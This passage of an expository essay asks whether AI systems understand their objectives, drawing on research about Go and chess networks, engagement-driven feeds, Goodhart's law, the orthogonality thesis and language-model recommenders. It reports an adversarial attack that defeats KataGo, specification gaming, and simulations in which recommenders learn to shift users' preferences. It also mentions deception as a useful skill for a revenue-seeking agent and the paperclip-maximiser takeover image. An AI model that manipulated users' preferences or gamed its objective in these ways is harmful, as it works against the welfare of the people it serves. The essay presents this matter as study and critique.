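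Networks trained to win can also represent future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a top chess program, with its search turned off. They gave the network difficult puzzles and replaced its internal information about one square at a time with information from a slightly different position. Information about squares used later in the winning sequence was unusually important for choosing the first move. In puzzles where the network identified a single best line, a simple probe predicted its move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. This is evidence of causal understanding, since choosing a move by its later consequences requires information about what leads to what. The evidence covers short sequences in selected puzzles, and the network may rely on simpler patterns elsewhere.

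In Go, a *ladder* is a chase in which one player keeps threatening a group as it flees diagonally across the board, and a single distant stone can decide whether the group escapes. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* traces how Leela Zero, another superhuman program, judges ladders to a very small set of its network's components. The cyclic attack also works on Leela Zero. The same network can therefore contain a specialised method for one kind of capture and fail badly at another. This fits the view that understanding is a set of separate abilities better than the view that a system either understands or doesn't.

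Some of what these programs learn is useful to people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched for new chess ideas inside DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself. They looked for patterns of internal activity that distinguished its choices from plausible alternatives. They kept a pattern only if it was largely absent from human games and another network could learn from positions that illustrated it. Four leading grandmasters then attempted some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the new positions than in the first set.

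Four grandmasters are too few to show how much the lessons helped, and practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, if the ideas helped them in positions they had not studied, AlphaZero must have learned something more general than a list of moves. This supports the view that AlphaZero has a causal understanding of some features of chess, although a teacher's ideas can be useful even if the teacher can't explain them. The researchers, rather than AlphaZero, found the ideas and chose the examples.

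All these networks also have predictive understanding of their scores, at least in familiar positions, but none of the results shows purposive understanding. Games are a poor test of it because winning is usually what the players care about, rather than a proxy for something else. The passing trick is a partial exception, because the adversary won under the official scoring without gaining the control of the board that the scoring is meant to measure. Nothing in its training rewarded it for distinguishing the two.

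### What one strange failure shows

People who understand a subject can also fail in strange ways, so the cyclic attack does not prove that KataGo never understood Go. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

Experts have blind spots within their own fields too. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth, and 20 of the radiologists missed it. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave chess experts a position with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had seen the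 familiar sequence said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first. These radiologists and chess players still understood their work, so one bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system completely lacks understanding.

People recover from such errors more easily than KataGo does. A radiologist can see the gorilla as soon as someone points it out, and a person fooled by the two lines can use a ruler. Wu notes that rings can also confuse human Go players at first, but that they usually grasp the idea quickly once someone explains it. KataGo can check its judgement by searching, but even 10 million visits were often not enough to correct it. Retraining on many examples fixed its judgement of similar positions, but it still misjudged other rings. This is strong evidence that KataGo lacks a general grasp of how capture works, although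 it judges ordinary groups very well.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because KataGo's network did not change between games. A person who could form no new memories might also fall for the same trick every time. The adversary also trained against a fixed copy of KataGo for the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor. Nobody has been able to train that way against a human champion. An adversary that did would probably find mistakes that the champion made repeatedly, but they are much less likely to be mistakes that an amateur could easily avoid.

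## Do harmful side effects show that a system misunderstands its objective?

A feed is a better test of purposive understanding than a game of Go, because engagement is only a proxy for users' welfare. If a feed's objective is engagement, and engagement rises while its users become angrier, sleep less or wish they had stopped sooner, the harm does not show that the system misunderstood its objective. It shows that engagement was a poor proxy for the users' welfare, which can happen for several reasons.

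### Three explanations

One possibility is that the system has no information about welfare. It records clicks and watch time, which may not show whether people were glad to have watched.

Harmful side effects can also occur when a system has the relevant information but its score doesn't include it. A platform can ask users whether a post was worth seeing and train a model to predict their answers, but the predictions don't affect the feed if their weight in the score is zero.

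The last is that the owners chose the score knowing what it would cost users, because it was profitable.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. In an essay on recommender systems, Vendrov and Nixon suggest both better ways of learning from users' feedback and stronger incentives for companies. Better feedback would supply missing information, while stronger incentives would matter more if companies already know about the harm.

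The most useful test is to change only the score. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance that a user will click on post A and an 8% chance that the user will later regret seeing it. For post B, the chances are 8% and 1%. A ranks first if the score is the chance of a click. If the company subtracts the chance of regret, A scores 0.02 and B scores 0.07, so B ranks first. If users are better off after such a change, the system already had useful information that its score did not include. If the company cannot predict regret well, changing the score will achieve little until it collects better data.

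This test can't distinguish a deliberate choice from an oversight, because both produce the same feed. To tell them apart, one needs to know what the owners had learned and which alternatives they rejected. Regulators with access to internal documents are best placed to find this out. Lerman mentions internal research by platforms suggesting that many users feel worse about themselves after use. This gave the companies a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that they knew their ranking was the cause. When X's staff noticed that angry replies were spreading provocative posts, they changed the weights. If they had left the weights alone after noticing this, that would have been evidence of a deliberate choice.

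None of the three explanations requires the system to have misunderstood anything. Understanding what an objective is for might not prevent the harm either. A tutor who knows what exam marks are for may still teach from a leaked paper if the school pays by results. According to the orthogonality thesis, even a highly intelligent general system could pursue a goal as narrow as increasing a click count.

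### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose people click on articles either because the articles are good or because the headlines are misleading. In a random sample, articles with more clicks may well be better on average. But a ranker that selects the most-clicked articles also selects the most misleading headlines, and writers who see which headlines succeed will write more like them. Clicks then become a worse guide to quality, even if the ranker predicts them perfectly.

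### Impulse and considered preference

Goodhart's law does not predict when engagement and welfare will diverge. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers a model in which they diverge because of a conflict within the user. It compares the user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves chips, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

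In the model, a user sees one item after another and acts on both considered preference and impulse. The user's considered preference is to continue until they have had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that they still want more. Each item they want is worth v on average, and each item they see costs W, the value of what they could have done instead. But each item also has a probability p of triggering an impulse to see the next one, whether or not the user still wants to. The expected results of a visit are

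engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants, and the second covers those the user views only on impulse. Users who expect negative welfare stay away, so both quantities are zero.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average.

| Content | Items seen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
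| No impulse (p = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds genuine interest for longer (q = 5/6, p = 0) | 6 | 3 |
| Harder to put down (p = 1/2) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder still (p = 5/7) | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slightly harder again (p = 3/4) | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tries the second and third kinds of content sees visits lengthen from five items to six in both cases, so it can't tell that one change helped users and the other hurt them. If it keeps making its content harder to put down, engagement rises until a visit is worth nothing to the user, who then abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

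Impulse is not always harmful, since gripping content may also be better. If each item's value rises by 0.8 × p in this example, welfare increases from 2.5 to 3.5 as p goes from 0 to 1/2. Welfare then falls while engagement keeps rising to about 11 items, at which point welfare is again zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes entirely from missing information. They also assume that users can judge in advance whether a visit will be worthwhile. People who underestimate their own impulses might keep coming back even when visits leave them worse off, which would make engagement an even worse guide to their happiness.

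In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) ask what a platform should do if it does have the information. In their model, each item has a lasting value, called enrichment, and an instant appeal, called temptation. People choose by a weighted average of the two, and they can always do something else instead. The following invented example weights the two equally.

| Option | Lasting value | Instant appeal | Average |
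|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Comedy | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reality show | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Scrolling on a phone instead | 1 | 9 | 5 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user picks up the phone instead and gets a value of 1. If it recommends all three programmes, the user picks the reality show and gets 3. Recommending only the comedy is the best policy because it gives the user 6. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

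The best recommendation also depends on what else the user could be doing. If they should be revising for an exam, which has a lasting value of 9 and an appeal of 2, the comedy would tempt them away from something better, so the platform should recommend nothing tempting.

Anwar and colleagues propose estimating lasting value by comparing people's ratings with their choices, assuming that people think more about value when they rate something than when they choose it. Their method beat systems that ignored temptation in simulations and in tests on a public set of film ratings. But a system that used the same estimates to maximise viewing would recommend the reality show. Information about welfare therefore helps users only if the score rewards using it.

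A simulation of travel recommendations gives a rough idea of how much a recommender's score and its knowledge of travellers each matter. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) found that a standard recommender left 39.7% of simulated travellers worse off than if they had chosen their own outing. Rules that withheld suggestions unlikely to be worth the trip reduced this to about 31%, and a recommender with much better knowledge of travellers' preferences reduced it to 27.8%. The rules also relied on estimates of travel costs, so the first improvement did not come purely from a different score. Because the travellers were simulated, the results don't show how large either effect would be on a real feed.

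### What Twitter users said they wanted

The best-known evidence from a real feed is an audit of Twitter, now X. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from. Comparing two timelines for the same person controls for who they chose to follow.

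The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings normally vary.

| Outcome | Algorithm's timeline compared with the chronological one |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
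| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so the audit does not show that the feed as a whole left them worse off. But the political tweets the algorithm chose were angrier, and participants were less likely to say they wanted them. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm's timeline made people spend more time on the site. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the algorithm favoured emotional and toxic tweets.

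Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets for each person, scoring each tweet by whether the person had said they wanted to see more like it, and kept the top ten. The new timeline was less angry and hostile than the algorithm's, and readers felt happier. Both timelines drew on the same pool of tweets, so the difference came from the ranking.

This comes close to changing only the score, but the new ranking used survey answers that Twitter did not have. Many platforms train models to predict such answers, according to Milli and colleagues, but engagement still dominates their rankings. Survey answers are much rarer than clicks, so they are harder to predict. This suggests a mixture of the first two explanations, in which platforms have some information about what users value, but it is poor and they give it little weight. Profit may not fully explain the low weight, since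 experts from seven platforms agreed that using surveys in ranking can improve retention.

Stated preferences are also a proxy. The new timeline was less hostile almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers saw fewer tweets from political opponents. People may sincerely want such a feed even if it isn't good for them or for public debate.

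The audit has other limits. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one at a time instead of scrolling past them. The algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, because people write what gets attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts attracted more attention.

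A newer study suggests which part of the score may be responsible. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts by accounts they followed, and −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

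People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. Replies matched less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but X gave them far more weight than likes. If this weighting explains the mismatch, X could reduce it by changing one number, without collecting new data. Epstein and colleagues have not tested that. X has since cut the usual weight on replies, but it has also changed many other things, so a simple comparison of feeds before and after would not show whether the cut reduced the mismatch.

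### The sleep-reminder experiment

A field experiment in China shows what can happen when a system gets new data but keeps its old objective. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record friendly videos of under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep.

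From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the system boosted reminder videos for a random 10% of users if they opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. It added a small bonus to the videos' scores, which made one more likely to appear. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so the campaign directly changed at most one of the about 400 videos the platform recommends to a typical user each day, or 0.25%.

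Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the boosted group received a reminder to go to bed, compared with 2% of the others. The boosted group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, and 2.18% more overall. Most of the boosted group never received a reminder, so the effect on users who received one because of the boost must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that these users' late-night use rose by about 93%.

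The effect outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Two checks support the result. Users who never opened the app at night showed no difference, and live-stream viewing, which the video feed's ranking does not control, showed none either.

According to the researchers, the system had been showing some people too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. The reminders produced new responses, and the system learned from them. Afterwards, it recommended more videos in categories popular with fans of celebrity content. The share of videos about games rose by about 4% of its previous level, while the share about books fell by about 2%.

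The celebrity videos might instead have worked as advertisements that made people want more of the same. Users should then have become more willing to watch recommended videos related to celebrities in particular. They became more willing to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, with no clear link to celebrity content. This fits a system that had become better at choosing videos within each category, but it does not rule out advertising. The reminders may, for example, have made people fonder of the whole app. Luo and colleagues also report that the shift towards celebrity content was largest among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, as their explanation predicts, but the differences between the groups are too uncertain to add much support.

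If the explanation is right, the system improved its predictive understanding but still gave no weight to the purpose of the campaign. It treated a viewer who stayed up as evidence of demand, whereas anyone who understood what the reminders were for would have counted that viewer as a failure. After the campaign, the system had new data but was scored the same way as before, so better information led to more late-night viewing.

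That information was about people's tastes. The experiment did not measure their welfare, and some viewers may have been happy with the extra videos. The platform could not easily have predicted the result, so it looks like an accident, although the company had chosen a score that rewards viewing at any hour. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use similar campaigns to find hidden demand. A company that ran another sleep campaign for that reason would be raising late-night use deliberately.

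### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

In the researchers' account, the Chinese system learned what its users already liked. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the stronger claim that such systems change what people like. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quotes Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that the best way to get clicks is to make users more predictable. According to Russell, people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so an algorithm that maximises clicks will learn to make people more extreme. If he is right, the harm would come from the system learning too well what produces clicks, not from misunderstanding its objective.

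The argument depends on how far into the future the system is trained to optimise. Suppose a user clicks on 10% of ordinary posts and 8% of angry political ones, but becomes a convert after seeing 50 angry posts and then clicks on 20% of them. Over 500 posts, the ordinary ones would bring 50 clicks and the angry ones 94, with 4 from the first 50 posts and 90 from the rest. A ranker trained only on the next click would always show the ordinary posts. A ranker trained on total clicks could learn to show the angry ones, losing one click over the first 50 posts to gain 45 over the rest.

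Simulations confirm that this incentive can exist. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a series of steps. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard algorithm of this kind learned to recommend media in a way that shifted simulated users' preferences.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared several recommenders on simulated users. One trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point. A myopic one did the same to a lesser degree, so a system can shift preferences without any incentive to plan ahead. Another was trained with a penalty for moving preferences away from where random recommendations would have taken them. It caused less unwanted change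 and still produced engagement, so here too changing the score changed the behaviour. But the researchers decided in advance how recommendations would affect preferences. The results therefore show what a system could learn if people were malleable in that way, but they don't measure how malleable people are.

Some platforms train systems to look ahead. Carroll and colleagues cite reinforcement learning work by YouTube and Meta that improved performance in practice, so the incentive to influence preferences may exist outside simulations. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence actually occurs.

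Sceptics think the effect Russell describes is probably small. zdgroff argues that changing people is hard, and that any gain in clicks would be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. Introducing someone to a new YouTube channel may also change what they watch without changing what they want, because they may not have known the channel existed. A commenter, reallyeli, offers the simpler explanation that algorithms show extreme content because people click on it. Such an algorithm may still make people more extreme, but without having learned that extreme people are more predictable.

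Research that Milli and colleagues review partly supports the sceptics. Studies of YouTube found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than recommendations. A 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents over periods of up to three months. However, the experiment could not detect slower effects that the algorithms might have by changing what everyone posts, and results from these platforms may not apply to others.

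Russell's claim is about why the algorithm shows the content, so even a clear change in political views would not confirm it. Reallyeli suggests a more direct test, in which the algorithm chooses between a post that many people will click on and one that fewer will click on but that will make those who do more polarised. A system that regularly chose the second, and gained clicks later as a result, would be behaving as Russell describes. Researchers would also have to check that users' preferences had changed, not just their viewing. The sleep-reminder campaign altered people's viewing for weeks, but it may only have revealed tastes they already had.

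## Does having only one objective keep a system narrow?

In Russell's argument, a system that maximises clicks can steer people's opinions over months, which is a sophisticated skill. Having one simple objective does not rule out such a skill, because the number of objectives a system has does not determine how broad its abilities are. A car's navigation software may balance travel time, tolls and fuel, but it can still only plan routes. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, pursues a single reward.

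### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known version of this point is the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant system might aim only to count the grains of sand on an island. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the end is. The word "almost" allows for exceptions. An intelligent mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal.

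Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would not necessarily realise that counting sand is pointless and stop. He cites David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, the system's existing desires might be strong enough to override the belief that its task is pointless, or great intelligence might not lead to that belief.

Other philosophers hold that some goals are irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday. Bostrom answers that such a man could still be an excellent planner, and so intelligent in the relevant sense. Similarly, he says a system might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp objective moral facts.

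Critics complain that these replies make the thesis true by definition, because Bostrom defines "intelligence" to exclude anything that would conflict with the goal. The complaint is reasonable if the thesis is meant to describe everything we value in a mind. It matters less for predicting behaviour, since a planner with no moral insight can still be very effective. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, partly by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist.

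The thesis is only that a broad system could have a narrow goal. It doesn't cover whether training a system on a narrow goal would make it broad.

### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and two colleagues at DeepMind argue that a system with only one objective could still develop general intelligence. They use "reward" for a single number that an agent receives at each step as a measure of progress, and they hypothesise that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about the location. An agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a pebble-collecting company. On this view,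 the choice of reward hardly matters if the environment is rich enough.

The main evidence from Silver and colleagues is AlphaZero, whose only reward in Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Researchers had previously treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and AlphaZero learned all of them together. The same method produced different skills in chess. But AlphaZero learned only Go from playing Go, however many games it played. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that Go is a simple environment, and their claim about richer environments is an extrapolation.

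TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the paper by Silver and colleagues keeps asserting that reward is enough without offering specific evidence. The objection is partly fair, because the researchers call their claim about learning agents a conjecture and do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need. Collecting the most pebbles might require an agent to found a company, which it might never learn to do by trial and error.

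In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to using a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues had suggested that a reward could be a weighted combination of several objectives, but weighted sums can miss good compromises. In an invented example, a company has rated three feeds for revenue and for users' welfare, and can launch only one.

| Feed | Revenue | Welfare |
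|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

If revenue has weight w and welfare has weight 1 − w, then A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w), and B always scores 4. At least one of A and C always scores 5 or more, so B never has the highest score, whatever the weights. Yet a company that required at least 3 on both revenue and welfare would choose B.

This is a problem with weighted sums more than with single scores. If the company rates each feed by the lower of its two numbers, it still has one score, and B scores highest. Other preferences are harder to reduce to a number. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of strict priority, such as when the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in revenue.

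They also argue that an agent that sees only a total has no basis for adapting when its priorities change, whereas one that learns about each part separately can adjust almost at once. X's feed has some of this flexibility despite its single score, because staff can reweight Phoenix's predictions without retraining it.

Evolution is the closest thing to a real test of the hypothesis, and both groups discuss it. Natural selection favours one thing, reproductive success, and has produced minds with very broad abilities. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the resulting animals have separate drives for food, water and company rather than a single goal, and that no known signal in the brain combines everything into one reward. Evolution therefore supports the idea that one objective can lead to broad abilities, but the process took billions of years and worked by producing animals with many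 objectives.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for learning, imitation and the basic use of language. They even allow that an agent with one reward might develop several internal ones, as animals did, though they think it more practical to design them in. Much of their case concerns safety, and they compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. That comparison makes sense only if a system with one trivial objective could become extremely capable.

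### Later work on single rewards

The idea that all goals amount to maximising one reward holds only under certain conditions, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that these conditions exclude goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts, such as a duty that no amount of money could outweigh.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that many biological drives work as minimum requirements, which a single reward can't always represent. For example, a company might want its advertising to bring in as much revenue as possible while keeping complaints below 1% on average.

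| Campaign | Revenue per 1,000 views | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | $30 | 1.4% |
| Ordinary | $20 | 0.9% |
| Cautious | $10 | 0.4% |

The company must choose the ordinary campaign over the aggressive one. Now suppose the campaign it chooses will run only half the time, and the cautious campaign will run the other half. The aggressive mixture earns $20 with 0.9% complaints, and the ordinary mixture earns $15 with 0.65%, so the company should switch to the aggressive one. An agent that maximises the average of a single reward would never switch, because mixing the same campaign equally into both options can't change which has the higher average.

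*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that using several rewards also fails to express some goals. All these results are about which goals people can specify. They are little evidence about breadth, because a system can become broad while pursuing a goal that is easy to specify.

Silver and Sutton, two of the original four, have qualified their position. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they still think one reward might produce broad intelligence, but say this does not appear to be enough for a general-purpose AI that people can steer. They propose a reward that adapts to the user. If someone asks to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a score, then adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user is. The agent would still maximise one number at a time, but the number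 would depend on the request.

### One objective given to three systems

Suppose a company gives three systems the same objective, to raise its advertising revenue.

| System | What it can do | What would help it raise revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker | Put ten existing adverts in order | Predicting clicks and comparing bids |
| Writer | Compose a 30-word advert | Language, product knowledge, a sense of what persuades people |
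| Online agent | Anything a person can do with a computer and a bank account | Almost any skill, including programming, negotiation and deception |

Systems that all maximise revenue can need different abilities because they have different actions available. A system that ranks ten items can choose among 3,628,800 orders, and knowing French would help it find a better one only if that improved its click predictions. A system that writes 30-word texts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10¹²⁰ possible sequences, nearly all of them nonsense, so it needs grammar before it can sell anything. An agent that can act online could start a video site, recruit advertisers or lobby against privacy laws.

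A system may fail to acquire an ability even if its objective rewards it. If an agent rewarded for earning money online began by pressing keys at random, it would almost certainly never earn its first dollar, and so would have no reward to learn from. It would have a much better chance if it had first learned from a large body of human writing, so training data can matter as much as the objective.

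The time horizon matters too. A writer judged on five years' revenue, not just today's, also has to predict which customers will feel cheated by a misleading headline and which advertisers will leave. A longer horizon makes more knowledge useful, but it slows learning.

Breadth also depends on the variety of situations a system faces. A writer that only advertises one shampoo in one city might manage with a few stock phrases, but these would fail if it had to sell thousands of products in many countries. The theorems discussed earlier support this, since the knowledge they guarantee grows with the range of goals and conditions a system can handle.

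### Predicting the next word

Large language models are the clearest case of one training objective producing broad abilities. During *pre-training*, a model reads an enormous amount of text and estimates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. A probability of 1/2 gives an error of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives an error of 3 bits. Training reduces the average error.

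The knowledge that helps to predict the next word varies from text to text. Knowing some law helps with a contract, and being able to multiply helps with "17 × 24 =". Silver and Sutton observe that a single language model can now write poetry, solve physics problems, diagnose medical issues and summarise legal documents.

The Othello network described earlier had essentially the same objective but learned only about Othello, so the difference in breadth came mostly from the data, along with the size of the model.

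Language models are not a pure example, however, because the assistants people use have been trained on several objectives, one after another. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in *post-training*, developers may train a model to imitate good answers, then reward it for answers that people prefer or for solutions to maths and coding problems that a computer can check. An assistant gets much of its breadth from pre-training, but its ability to follow instructions and solve hard problems owes a lot to these later stages.

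Users can also choose a language model's task after pre-training, for example by asking for a poem or a translation, whereas a feed ranker can only rank.

### AdLlama

Meta's AdLlama, described in a paper by Jiang and colleagues, combines broad pre-training with a narrow final objective. It is a version of Llama 2 Chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In a tool for Facebook advertisers, it suggests variations on a text the advertiser has written. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions, then selects up to five versions to run.

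AdLlama started as a model that Meta had trained to imitate examples of rewritten adverts, some by a larger language model and some by contractors. The researchers then took past cases in which an advertiser had tested several texts with the same image, title and target audience. They paired the texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as better. A second model learned from these pairs to score any advert, and AdLlama learned to write adverts that scored well. One penalty discouraged long texts, and another discouraged AdLlama from moving too far from the model it started as.

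In the 10-week trial, from February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave each of 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation-trained model. Advertisers with AdLlama got clicks on about 3.3% of views, compared with about 3.1% for the others, a relative gain of 6.7%. Given the reported margin of error, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, though no more adverts. This suggests that they liked its suggestions. But Meta's delivery system shows the variations that perform best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from giving it more variations to choose from.

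Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear training signal. They also note that the model learned from a single batch of past results, so it could not try new styles and see how people responded. Balancing clicks against creativity or an advertiser's preferred tone would require several objectives.

AdLlama learned to write during pre-training, and training on clicks then taught it which kinds of writing attract clicks. The trial measured only advertising results, so we can't tell how much of Llama's wider ability AdLlama kept.

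### Recommenders built on language models

Some recent recommenders give better evidence on that point. They convert each video or product into a short code, add the codes to a language model's vocabulary, and train the model to predict the next item a user will choose, much as it would predict the next word.

YouTube now uses such a system, which He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) describe in *PLUM*. It starts from Google's Gemini, continues training on watch histories and video descriptions, and then learns to predict which videos users will click on. To find out what each stage contributed, the researchers trained four versions and measured how often the next video a user watched was among each version's top ten suggestions.

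| Starting point | Without the middle stage | With the middle stage |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | 19% | 27% |
| Pre-trained language model | 23% | 28% |

General pre-training improved results by four percentage points on its own, but by only one when the model had also gone through the middle stage. For this task, knowledge of YouTube helped more than general knowledge. In live tests, adding the system's suggestions raised click rates by 0.76% for long videos and 4.96% for short ones, compared with taking more suggestions from the best existing system. The model could still write ordinary text after the middle stage, but He and colleagues do not report whether it could after the final training on clicks.

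The Chinese video platform Kuaishou tested a single generative model on its main feeds, which have 400 million daily users. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports that the model matched the platform's whole chain of older ranking systems. Adding a second model to select among its suggestions raised the time people spent in the main app by 0.54%. But the generative model had learned only from recommendation data. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025), also from Kuaishou, describes such systems as specialists that lack world knowledge and cannot follow instructions.

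They therefore built a new recommender from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and tested both on general tasks.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Recommender built from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 54.8% | 49.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| Broad knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 72.4% | 53.4% |

The recommender kept nearly all of its mathematical ability but lost a good deal of its broad knowledge. To keep even this much, the researchers mixed general text into the training, because learning from recommendation data alone tends to make a model forget other things. They later had the original Qwen3 grade the new model's answers to general questions, to restore abilities that had declined. Training for one objective can therefore make a broad system narrower unless developers work to prevent it.

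Kuaishou's latest model adds step-by-step reasoning. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) states that a model trained only on sequences of items cannot develop this ability, because the data contain no reasoning. Adding text was not enough at first, since earlier models that reasoned before recommending did no better than those that answered directly. Reasoning began to help after the researchers taught the model what each item code meant and gave it structured examples of how a user's interests develop. They report that the new model keeps Qwen3-8B's general abilities.

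### Generalists, specialists and services

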